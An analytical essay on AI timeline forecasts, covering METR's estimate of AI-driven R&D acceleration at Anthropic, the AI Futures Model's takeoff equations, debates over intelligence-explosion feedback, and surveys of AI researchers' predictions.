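Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at AC. Growing the extra output from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the AC would arrive in May 2028. The table changes one input at a time.

| Inputs | Months from August 2026 | Date of AC |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 | May 2028 |
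| Uplift at AC of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Present uplift of 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.04 | 44 | Spring 2030 |

The choice of threshold matters little here, although it was a major problem with time horizons. Raising it from 20 to 32, the full model's median, delays the forecast date by less than four months. The present uplift matters much more, and it is poorly known even though the speed-up is already happening.

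The figure of 1.04, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound, comes from an experiment by METR. METR (2026) had found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by 20% in the first half of 2025, and it began a second study that August with more developers and newer tools. The second study's estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.04 to 1.2. But many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, so the study probably missed the people who gained most from AI, and METR considers the result unreliable.

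At the other end, Anthropic's staff gave an average estimate of 4 in an April 2026 survey. METR (2026), which ran its own survey that spring, says the most serious problem with the method is that people answer complex quantitative questions inaccurately. Counting code avoids this problem but has others. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that this implies researchers were more than twice as productive, provided the code was as good and as concise as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 is a compromise that also takes account of a private estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, of 1.7 for all AI research labour.

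The doubling time comes mainly from Anthropic's surveys, in which coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The extra output (uplift minus 1) grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Part of that rise came from one unusually strong model, Claude Mythos Preview. If it had arrived when Anthropic's long-term trend implied, the doubling time would have been about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo lengthened this to 5 months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

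Staff probably exaggerate, but if they always exaggerate the extra output by the same factor, the doubling time stays the same. If they exaggerated more as the tools became more impressive, the true doubling time would be longer. Suppose the early figure of 1.25 was right but the true figure in April was 2. The extra output would then have doubled twice instead of about three and a half times, and the corrected doubling time would be a little over six months.

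### Revenue

The revenue method uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. The August update fits an exponential curve to the leading AI developer's revenue at each level of the index. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points, and the index was rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters then guess how much a company would be earning when it first had an AC. Linking revenue to capability instead of time lets the forecast allow for AI speeding up research, or for slower construction of data centres.

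Revenue is easy to measure, but its growth rate is uncertain. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Much of that acceleration came from Anthropic's rising share of the total, since Anthropic was growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. The AI Futures Project expects Anthropic to slow down and uses median growth rates of five- to sevenfold a year. A hundredfold increase takes 2.9 years at the lower rate and 2.4 at the higher, compared with two years at tenfold. Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company gives to customers rather than research, neither of which is strong evidence of whether AI can code.

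With Kokotajlo's inputs, the methods based on time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave nearly the same date for the AC, which made him somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if different people had chosen the inputs. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing, but they admit they may have been unconsciously biased, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's output before he set his uplift estimates. The forecasters' final dates also differed far more than the dates from Kokotajlo's three methods, with medians for the AC of November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

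### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In August none of these forecasters had a good measurement of how much AI was speeding up a whole company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the first attempt at one by outsiders with extensive access. METR's staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published on 5 November. According to Zvi, who reproduces METR's list, they had benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training methods and computing power, staff surveys, counts of code, and figures for spending on AI agents; they also did about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive.

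The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025 the company's models have gained points 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years of progress at the old rate in one year. Anthropic's earlier estimate, published with its model Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. METR's estimate of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer internal models. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these models finished training between July and October.

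METR's overall estimate of a doubling (range 1.3 to 3) compares October 2026 with March 2024 to October 2025, and also draws on evidence METR could not publish. The index favours tasks that a computer can check, so progress on vaguer work may be slower. The earlier rate may also have been unusually low, which would make any later rate look fast. On the other hand, some growth rates had recently risen further, and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful the models had become.

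METR then estimated how much of the speed-up came from AI. Its figure of about 80% is a guess and applies only to the present acceleration. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. It is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, which rules out the most obvious alternative explanation. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and rarely contributes fully autonomously, though METR saw signs that this would soon change. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence.

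Outsiders cannot check the 80% because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report. The company said the removed material could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that the public must rely on METR's judgment more than is ideal. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR's finding about training compute does not rule this out, since a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. The doubling is therefore better supported than the claim that AI caused most of it.

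METR also looked for bottlenecks that would stop progress in the next 12 months and found no evidence of significant ones. It has little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

### Faster researchers and faster progress

Lifland and colleagues estimate from METR's two figures that AI is speeding up overall progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. If the causes multiply, the calculation is 2 to the power 0.8, which is 1.74. Replacing the 2 with METR's outer values of 1.3 and 3 gives 1.2 and 2.4.

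Making progress 1.7 times as fast is much harder than making staff 1.7 times as productive. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated earlier that, inside AI companies, AI speeds up engineering by a factor of 1.6 but overall progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.2. Engineers do only part of the research work. Research also needs computing power for experiments, which does not increase when people work faster. Better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress, and the rest comes from larger training runs and more spending on data.

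A rough formula shows the size of the difference. Suppose algorithms contribute 70% of normal progress, and that making all research staff *L* times as productive, with the same computing power for experiments, speeds up algorithmic progress by the square root of *L*. The overall pace is then

pace = 0.3 + 0.7 × √*L*.

If staff are 1.7 times as productive, overall progress is about 1.2 times as fast. For progress to be 1.7 times as fast, staff must be four times as productive. This formula is only an assumption, but any formula in which experiments also matter would show progress speeding up less than staff productivity. If the twelvefold gains reported in Anthropic's polls applied to all research work, the formula would give a pace of 2.7, well above the estimate of 1.7. People may be exaggerating, or they may be reporting gains on the tasks for which they use AI most.

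### The extrapolations of November 2026

Five days after METR published, the AI Futures Project produced new forecasts for the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), the milestone after the AC. The group reran its full model with METR's estimate and also extended several trends directly.

| Trend extended | Date of SAR | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | July or September 2027 | Progress keeps its recent, faster pace and automation speeds it up no further |
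| Automation levels at Anthropic | Late 2027 | Research tasks keep moving to higher levels of automation as they have recently |
| Uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 | The extra uplift from each point keeps increasing along a straight line |
| Self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 | Staff estimates are usable and uplift grows exponentially |

The research-taste extrapolation is a simplified version of the group's model. It takes an estimate of how well AI already chooses and interprets experiments, and extends it in a straight line until it matches the best human researchers. It gives July or September, depending on whether the inputs are held at their central values or allowed to vary, but the group doesn't report which date goes with which case. The starting level is hard to measure. The August update mentioned preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched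 expert humans on research-taste tasks, but these tasks had checkable answers, and much of research taste consists of judging ideas before anyone can check them.

The automation method uses a graph from Anthropic showing what share of its research tasks AI does at each of several levels of independence. Todd, whom Zvi quotes, extrapolated the same kind of data and projected that Claude would be leading Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. A percentage of tasks is easy to understand, but the date depends on the last few per cent, which may be the hardest to automate.

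Each point on the index seems to raise research productivity by a larger factor than it used to, and the uplift-per-point method extrapolates this trend. If staff estimates of past uplift are right, the trend leads to a SAR in December 2027. If nearly all of the speed-up came in the past year, the trend is steeper and the SAR arrives in July.

Extending self-reported uplift gives the latest date. The group thinks exponential growth may be too slow an assumption, because uplift should grow faster as AI takes over more of the work. That would make the date too late. The group also suspects that the self-reports are too high, which would make the date too early.

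The four methods give dates within a year of each other, but this agreement offers only limited reassurance because much of the data comes from Anthropic, and the forecasters name METR's assessment as the biggest single influence on their new views. If Anthropic's progress since October 2025 was partly a catch-up after a slow start, several of the dates would move later together. The group also says it published in a hurry and may have made modelling errors, though it thinks these are very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

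### What agents finish on their own

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues against such forecasts using the short 80% time horizons at OpenAI and Google described earlier. The OpenAI figure is already adjusted upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and tool failures. He finds that the horizons in the original AI 2027 scenario were more than 100 times as long as those in the companies' data.

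The two figures being compared differ in several ways. A benchmark estimate 33 times OpenAI's 16 minutes is about nine hours, which is longer than any 80% horizon METR has measured. It comes from a rule of thumb that the horizon doubles with every five ECI points. The gap would be about 15-fold if OpenAI's figure were compared with the four hours METR measured for Mythos Preview on its own tasks, although that is another company's model. METR also times people who are new to a task, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. Tasks timed for OpenAI's own staff would then look much shorter even if they were no easier.

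Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a much smaller gap. It estimates that the time horizon on randomly chosen tasks at AI companies is a half or a third of the horizon on METR's tasks, and that this gap is not growing quickly. For software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to verify, it estimates a horizon about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks. An AI's time horizon can therefore differ by a factor of 40 or more between kinds of work, so a forecaster who uses one number has to say which work it describes.

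In OpenAI's own data, the rising success rates described earlier are similarly uneven across tasks. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs, but only 35% of tasks launching them and 25% of tasks writing the code that runs models for users. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) also reports 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which OpenAI trains and tests models. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* gives rates for broader categories, with agents succeeding at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis and 43% of work on research infrastructure.

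OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. The figures understate progress if researchers gave agents harder work as the models improved, and overstate it if they learned to pick work that suits agents. This uncertainty equally weakens Naam's claim that the gap is widening and a forecast of rapid improvement. Google published figures for only one period, so the claim about growth rests on OpenAI's figures alone.

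According to iXBT, OpenAI's staff said humans came up with nearly all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although some specialists in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, had developed ideas with the company's coding agent. One of them thought humans were still better at judging which ideas deserved attention but was not at all sure this would last.

### Whether the evidence conflicts

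METR measured how quickly Anthropic's models were improving, and OpenAI and Google measured how often agents finish real tasks alone. Their results can both be right, because an agent that often fails can still save its user a lot of time. Suppose a researcher gives agents ten tasks that would each take a person three hours, and the agents complete 46% of them, OpenAI's October rate for tasks of that length. If checking each result takes 15 minutes and the researcher does the failed tasks by hand, the work takes the researcher just under 19 hours instead of 30, an uplift of 1.6. If checking each result takes an hour, the work takes about 26 hours and the uplift is only 1.15. OpenAI's success rates could therefore mean a large speed-up or a small one, depending on how long it takes to check the agents' work.

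Another part of OpenAI's report suggests a moderate speed-up. Its staff said they would give up a median of 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents for three months. If a team's output is proportional to its size, each person produces about 1.7 times as much with the agents, which gives a pace of about 1.2 under the formula above. This is only a rough check, because the question was hypothetical and output is not exactly proportional to team size. But the result is close to the change in OpenAI's index. iXBT reports that frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the ECI, which is 17% faster than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. Anthropic's index shows a 90% increase.

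The two companies' figures are harder to reconcile with each other than METR's are with Naam's. Epoch AI's period overlaps with OpenAI's, which hides part of any acceleration, and Anthropic's figure includes models that finished training as late as October. Anthropic may also get more out of its AI than OpenAI does. Or, as Naam suggests, Anthropic may have been behind the frontier, and much of its acceleration may have come from catching up. METR lists an unusually slow baseline among the possible faults in its own estimate, so forecasters should not assume that the whole industry is now moving at twice its old speed.

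Naam's evidence matters more for forecasts of full automation than for estimates of the present speed-up. If AI did three quarters of all coding instantly and none of the rest, uplift would be only 4. To reach Kokotajlo's 20, people must spend no more than 5% of the time the same work used to take them. The extrapolations reach a SAR in 2027 or 2028 only if agents soon become good at work they now mostly fail, including the 75% of tasks on OpenAI's serving code that they fail, and also learn to choose research worth doing. Agents have improved quickly this year, but neither METR's index nor OpenAI's success rates show how fast they are improving at the work that will be automated last.

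## Modelling the step from automated coding to superintelligence

The extrapolations described so far give dates for automated coding, or at most for automated AI research, both of which come before superintelligence. A company with an Automated Coder (AC) can have any experiment programmed almost at once, but people still choose the experiments and interpret the results, and the experiments still need computing power. A forecaster must therefore estimate the length of the takeoff separately. There is no past trend to extrapolate for this, because nobody has yet seen AI do research without people.

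The AI Futures Model of December 2025 produces both estimates in one simulation. It uses the same equations throughout, but the AI Futures Project divides the path into three stages because different factors drive progress in each. The first stage ends with the AC, and the second ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), whose research taste matches that of the best human researcher. In the third, AI improves itself without human help until it becomes superintelligent or approaches the limits of what software can do.

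### Coding, experiments and research taste

The model measures capability by effective compute,

*E* = *C* × *S*,

where *C* is the computing power that goes into training and *S* is software efficiency, the gain from better algorithms and data. The first stage uses *E* to project the time horizon, so the AC's date still depends heavily on the shape of the curve. With Kokotajlo's inputs of December 2025, the AC arrived in 2029. Replacing the superexponential curve with an exponential moved it to 2034, or to 2030 if the horizon kept doubling every four months, as it had done recently.

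Unlike a plain extrapolation, the model lets *C* and *S* speed up or slow down. The group expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and expected AI to do more of the research that raises *S*. The pace of that research depends partly on how many experiments a company can get through:

*X* = (*α* × *K*^*ρ* + (1 − *α*) × *L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*).

Here *K* is the computing power for experiments, raised to the power 0.65, and *L* is the square root of the amount of coding labour, human and AI together. Both inputs are scaled down this way because returns diminish. For example, a hundred coders working side by side don't finish a project a hundred times as fast. The weight *α* sets how much each input matters. The exponent *ρ* is about −0.155, and because it is negative, even unlimited coding labour gives only a limited speed-up.

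If *α* is one half, for example, a hundredfold increase in coding labour raises *L* tenfold and lets the company do 2.9 times as many experiments. The group is very unsure of the upper limit. Its 90% range for the research speedup from unlimited coding labour is 2 to 201 times.

The pace also depends on research taste, *T*, which sets how much the company learns from each experiment. A median researcher at an AI company has a taste of 1, and one at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7. AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, and AI replaces the researchers it surpasses. This barely raises the company's taste while AI is replacing only the weakest researchers, but once AI is better than nearly all of them, the company's taste rises as fast as the AI's.

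Taste multiplied by experiments gives research effort. Apart from a constant, software then improves at the rate

growth rate of *S* = *T* × *X* / *S*^*β*,

where *β* sets how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better. The second stage is short if automated coding speeds up research a great deal, if AI already has good taste when the AC arrives, or if its taste improves quickly.

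Few of these inputs come from direct measurement. METR measured the time horizons, and there are records of how computing power has grown. The AC's threshold, its research taste when it arrives and the effect of far more coding labour are judgments. The group estimated how fast taste improves from how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other measures, which assumes that research taste will behave like those other skills. This rate affects the length of the takeoff more than any other input. The model also assumes that each step up the scale of ability multiplies taste by about the same factor. A survey of 12 people supports this within the human range, but nobody has data for anything above it.

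### When the feedback sustains itself

Once AI does all the research, better software makes the AI a better researcher, and it then improves the software further. This feedback speeds up, rather than dying down, if taste improves faster than the work gets harder. Suppose taste grows in proportion to *E*^*m*, and the company has no new computing power and gains nothing more from faster coding. The growth rate of *S* is then proportional to *S*^(*m* − *β*). If *m* is larger than *β*, each improvement makes the next one come faster, which the AI Futures Project calls a taste-only singularity.

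In the model's median case, *m* is 0.248 and *β* is 0.315. Doubling software efficiency improves taste by 19% (2^0.248 is 1.19), but keeping up the same growth rate then takes 24% more research effort. Progress therefore slows a little, with each doubling of taste taking 2^(*β*/*m* − 1) times as long as the one before, or about 1.2 times.

The table shows the results for other values of *m*, assuming that the first doubling of taste takes a year and that software progress is not near a limit. It takes roughly four doublings to get from a SAR to a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), which the project places twice as far above the best human researcher as that person is above the median.

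| Improvement in taste when software efficiency doubles | Length of each taste doubling compared with the last | Four doublings | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19% (median case) | 1.2 times | 5.4 years | 26 years |
| 24% | the same | 4 years | 10 years |
| 57% | 0.7 times | 2.5 years | 3.2 years |

The feedback in the last row is about as strong as in the takeoff model behind AI 2027. The top two rows differ by five percentage points, far less than anyone can measure, yet progress slows down in one and is steadily exponential in the other. The difference between them is modest over four doublings and becomes large only over many more.

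In 38% of Lifland's runs, taste alone makes each doubling faster than the last. Takeoff can still happen in the median case because computing power keeps growing and automated coding continues to help.

### Why an early coding date goes with a fast takeoff

Runs that reach the coding milestone early also tend to have fast takeoffs. Each doubling of taste takes less than 0.7 times as long as the last in 17% of all runs, but in 35% of the runs that reach a Superhuman Coder (SC) in 2027. This is partly because some inputs increase the effect of automation both before and after the coding milestone, and partly because the forecasters built in a correlation between how quickly AI improves at coding and how quickly its taste improves. Kokotajlo was not sure the link was right. He thought takeoff might be extremely fast if coding took longer to automate, because companies would have built up vast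 amounts of computing power by then.

A forecaster who chooses separate medians for coding and takeoff, then adds them, ignores this link between the two periods. Suppose coding will take 2, 5 or 20 years and takeoff 1, 4 or 20 years, with each length equally likely. The medians add up to nine years. If the two periods are independent, the median total is 21 years, because one long period is enough to make the total long. If the shortest coding period always comes with the shortest takeoff, the middle with the middle and the longest with the longest, the median total is nine years. In that case, someone who learns that coding is two years away should expect superintelligence in three years, whereas adding the median takeoff would give six. The link also raises the chance of superintelligence within three years from one in nine to one in three.

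The AI 2027 takeoff supplement forecast takeoff only for the case where a superhuman coder arrived in March 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland reasoned that most obstacles that would prevent a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would have prevented a superhuman coder too. It would therefore be a mistake to add the supplement's takeoff of about one year to a coding date in the 2030s.

### The forecasts, and the change from AI 2027

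In the supplement, the AI Futures Project guessed how long people would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI's help and without more computing power for training. It then divided that time by how much AI would speed up the work, letting the speed-up rise along the way.

| Step | Time with human researchers only | Speed-up from AI, start to end | Median date of arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
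| SC to SAR | 15% chance of none, otherwise 4 years | 5 to 25 times | July 2027 |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | November 2027 |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | April 2028 |

At 25 times the human pace, 19 years of research would take nine months. If the speed-up grows smoothly from 25 to 250 times by the end of the step, the research takes about three and a half months, close to the supplement's estimate of four. The speed-ups therefore matter as much as the human-only times, and they too were largely judgments. For example, the forecasters expected an SC to make coding about 100 times as fast but research only five times as fast, because experiments would still take time to run and people would still have to discuss them.

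The four-year estimate for the first step came from a list of possible obstacles. An SC might need only new training environments (two years), or it might need more expensive ones or new science (about five years each). Four forecasters from FutureSearch gave a median of 0.55 years for this step with AI's help, compared with the supplement's 0.3. For the last step, the 80% range for the time humans alone would need ran from 2.4 years to a million years, and the range for the date of superintelligence ran from June 2027 to beyond 2100. The scenario has superintelligence arriving in December 2027 and does not show this spread.

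The newer model gives a slower takeoff. With Lifland's inputs, 26% of runs go from AC to superintelligence in less than a year and 43% in less than three years, while the median run takes about five years. Most of the change seems to come from how quickly AI's taste improves, which the group now estimates from past data. The supplement estimated the strength of the feedback crudely, working backwards from a guess for the step from SC to SAR. Even so, the new model gives a 38% chance of a takeoff from SC to superintelligence at least as fast as the old median. It also makes very slow takeoffs less likely, because it allows computing power to grow.

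The coding date also moved. With every input at its median, the SC arrives in December 2031, compared with January 2027 in the older model. Weaker feedback before the SC accounts for about two of the five years, partly because of the correction for diminishing returns mentioned earlier and partly because the old calculation, which contained a bug, overstated the speed-up from partly automated research. The limited supply of computing power for experiments, slower growth in computing power and staff, and revised inputs each add about a year. In February 2026 Kwa, at METR, reduced the model to eight inputs and got 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. Dates in the early 2030s therefore did not depend on the model's finer details, but both models shared the same basic picture of research and came before the evidence of late 2026.

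### What the model leaves out

Some omissions from the AI Futures Model probably make its modelled takeoff too slow. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes feedback loops in which AI improves software, AI designs better chips, and AI and robots build more chips. The model includes growing computing power but not AI's contribution to chip design, chip production or the wider economy. Its developers think this makes the model's probability of a takeoff lasting less than ten years too low. The model also leaves out the possibility that companies with huge amounts of AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer experiments.

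Data could slow progress more than the model allows, because the model treats progress in data as proportional to progress in algorithms. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that AI can generate its own training material where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and coding, because it can discard the wrong ones. That method may not extend to work with no reliable check. The essay *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that nobody gets good at solving problems without access to a source of them. On this view, general superintelligence requires slow and expensive use of AI in the real world, and a data centre full of excellent AI researchers would not be enough. This is a stronger reason to doubt the forecast for the step from SAR to superintelligence than to doubt the date of the SAR.

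The model also assumes that computing power will limit experiments, not the time needed to run them one after another. Kokotajlo listed this assumption among the things he wanted to think about more. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to worry about it. Growth can become infinite at a finite date only if the time for each cycle of the feedback loop rapidly approaches zero. In the table's fastest case, the tenth doubling takes about 15 days and the twentieth about ten hours. Unless training and testing a new system became that quick too, progress could still be faster than exponential, but it would not follow the curve to infinity.

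### Filtering the runs with METR's estimate

In November 2026 the group could compare the model with a new assessment from METR, which implied that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. Lifland and colleagues left the equations and input ranges unchanged and kept only the runs that matched this figure in that month. The median date for a SAR in those runs was February 2027, three months later.

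The filter selects runs in which AI is already good at research. In the median run, AI's research taste matched a median human researcher's by September 2026, and the filtered model also lets further automation speed up progress, so it gives an earlier date than the group's straight-line extrapolation of taste. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the median date moved later. Runs already at 1.2 in May needed less growth than most other runs to reach 1.7 by November, so they usually grew more slowly after that as well.

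Filtering is a reasonable way to learn from new evidence if the model is roughly right, but the observation suggests that it was not. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the fastest of the group's, fewer than 4% of runs had AI speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. Such runs usually reach that level because several inputs are extreme at once, and the same inputs then produce a very early SAR. If Anthropic reached 1.7 for a reason missing from the model, those runs may be a poor guide to what happens next. The filtered results also depend on the figure of 1.7, which is itself very uncertain.

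The group tried to find out why its model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion. The earliest date any of its methods gave was February 2027, and its final forecast gave only the year. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agreed that timelines should shorten but worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline instead of a possibility.

### Davidson's models and the case for weak feedback

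Tom Davidson has modelled the same feedback in several ways. His Full Takeoff Model of 2023 has separate equations for producing goods and services, hardware research and software research, with AI taking over more of each over time. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* summarizes the result as about three years from AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. A commenter on *The AI explosion might never happen* gives the median as 2.9 years, with an 80% range of 0.8 to 12.5. Davidson measures takeoff from an earlier point than the AI Futures Project does, so the two lengths are not directly comparable. His original inputs put AGI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he expected, and updated inputs give the late 2020s or early 2030s.

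A later model by Davidson and Houlden, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, covers only software. It holds computing power constant and assumes that the amount of AI research labour grows in proportion to the level of software. The result depends on the initial speed-up when AI takes over research, on how far software can improve before it reaches its limits, and on a parameter, *r*, which must be above 1 for progress to accelerate. The corresponding number in the AI Futures Model is *m*/*β*, which is about 0.8 in the median case, so the feedback would have to be about 27% stronger to sustain itself. By contrast, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which suggests an *r* above 1. Davidson also has a toy model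 that reaches superintelligence in about a year, but only if software feedback can sustain itself, which is disputed.

Naam thinks the feedback is much weaker. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he estimated that it would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to do research on its own eventually, and to become superhuman in fields where a computer can check every answer. But he argues that replacing human researchers would not remove diminishing returns, so a runaway loop would need a major conceptual breakthrough. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a similar conclusion from research spending. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, they find that each unit of AI progress has become more expensive and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

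If Naam's estimate refers to the same quantity as *r*, it puts *r* between 0.1 and 0.2. The difference from 0.8 matters even though all these values are below 1. If full automation immediately tripled the pace of software progress and no computing power were added, software efficiency could double about 24 times before the pace returned to normal with the AI Futures Model's median inputs. With the same *β* and Naam's values for *r*, it would double about six times. That would still multiply software efficiency by 64, so even weak feedback allows a large burst of progress.

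METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has doubled weighs against one of Naam's September arguments, that there was no sign yet of acceleration, but it does not settle the dispute. AI can speed up research while it takes over more of the work, even if the gains would fade once it had taken over everything. Testing *r* requires knowing how much each improvement in AI helps to produce the next, and METR's estimate combines that effect with the effect of AI doing a growing share of the work. The same problem affects the claim that *r* is above 1, because the past data come from research done mostly by people.

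The dispute also concerns how much many copies of an AI can achieve together. Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that adding agents solves many problems faster but does much less to make harder problems solvable. He finds that the gains in experiments are far smaller than those assumed in models of an intelligence explosion. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, widely attributed to a large swarm of agents, shows that a hard problem can be solved this way when its answer is checkable. Against Naam's view, Noahpinion quotes Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks AI research is surprisingly like that kind of mathematics, with many easy gains available to anyone persistent enough. AI research differs in at least one way that matters to the AI Futures Model, because testing an idea often requires a training run, which a proof does not.

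### What a six-week training delay changes

The model can also estimate how much a deliberate slowdown would delay the milestones. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

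The next day Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported that in the group's modelling the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. This is probably because research continues during the delay, so training uses better software when it starts, and in most of the model's runs software contributes more than computing power. The estimate would be too low if large training runs mattered more than the model assumes. Amodei was comparing the six weeks with a company's lead over its rivals, so both descriptions of the delay can be right.

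Delaying the use of new models in research has a larger effect. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to improve AI capabilities. Lifland estimates that if it did so throughout takeoff, a SAR would arrive about two weeks later and a TED-AI about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every small improvement to a model, would delay a SAR by about two months and a TED-AI by three and a half to five months. The delay grows between the two milestones because the wait applies to each new model before it can be used to help build the next.

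## Checking a model's date against surveys, markets and other forecasters

A simulation cannot account for mistakes in its own design. A forecaster therefore has to decide how far to trust the model, and how much weight to give people who reason differently, before reaching an all-things-considered forecast. Lifland explains several of his adjustments in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

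In April 2025 the two versions of the timelines model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a Superhuman Coder, but Lifland's own median was 2030. He gave some weight to the possibility that the model rested on a confusion, used a poor framework or left out something important. He also gave some weight to other models and rules of thumb, which mostly pointed to later dates. He then added a year to get a median of 2031 for AGI.

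In January 2026 he adjusted the newer AI Futures Model's dates, putting the Automated Coder about 1.5 years later and TED-AI about 1.5 years earlier, at the start of 2035. He thought the model's takeoff was too slow because of what it omitted about hardware and the wider economy. Together, the changes cut the time between the two medians from about five and a half years to two and a half. He gave reasons for the direction of each change but chose the sizes by judgment.

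A general fear of mistakes in a model justifies a wider spread of dates, but not in itself a later date, because an unknown mistake could make the model's date too early or too late. The median moves later if the forecaster falls back on views that give later dates than the model, so those views need checking too.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The longest-running survey comes from AI Impacts, a research group. In October 2023 Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. They asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming that science continues undisrupted. They call this high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and unlike TED-AI it seems to include physical work. Grace and colleagues report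 a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% date is 13 years earlier than in their 2022 survey.

They also asked when all occupations would become fully automatable, and the median answer was 2116, 69 years after the 2047 median for HLMI. These answers are inconsistent, because occupations consist of tasks. Machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could also do every occupation, so full automation should be possible no later than HLMI. Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation also requires economic deployment, but the question was when occupations would be "automatable", which concerns what is possible. They also note that changing the framing within a single definition can move the median by 10 to 15 years. Citing only 2047 or only 2116 therefore leaves out how much the answer depends on the wording.

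AI Impacts ran a newer round of the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median was now 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for all occupations. The gap had narrowed to 56 years, and AI Impacts could not fully explain it. AI Impacts had sent invitations to almost 20,000 addresses, and about 10% replied. People at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which the sample was drawn.

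The survey's median for HLMI was 45 years away in 2016, 37 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024. That drop of 27 years in eight years is evidence against the old claim that people always place human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, although the two latest medians do fall within that range. Sarma and colleagues repeat the claim but warn that it comes from a limited set of predictions.

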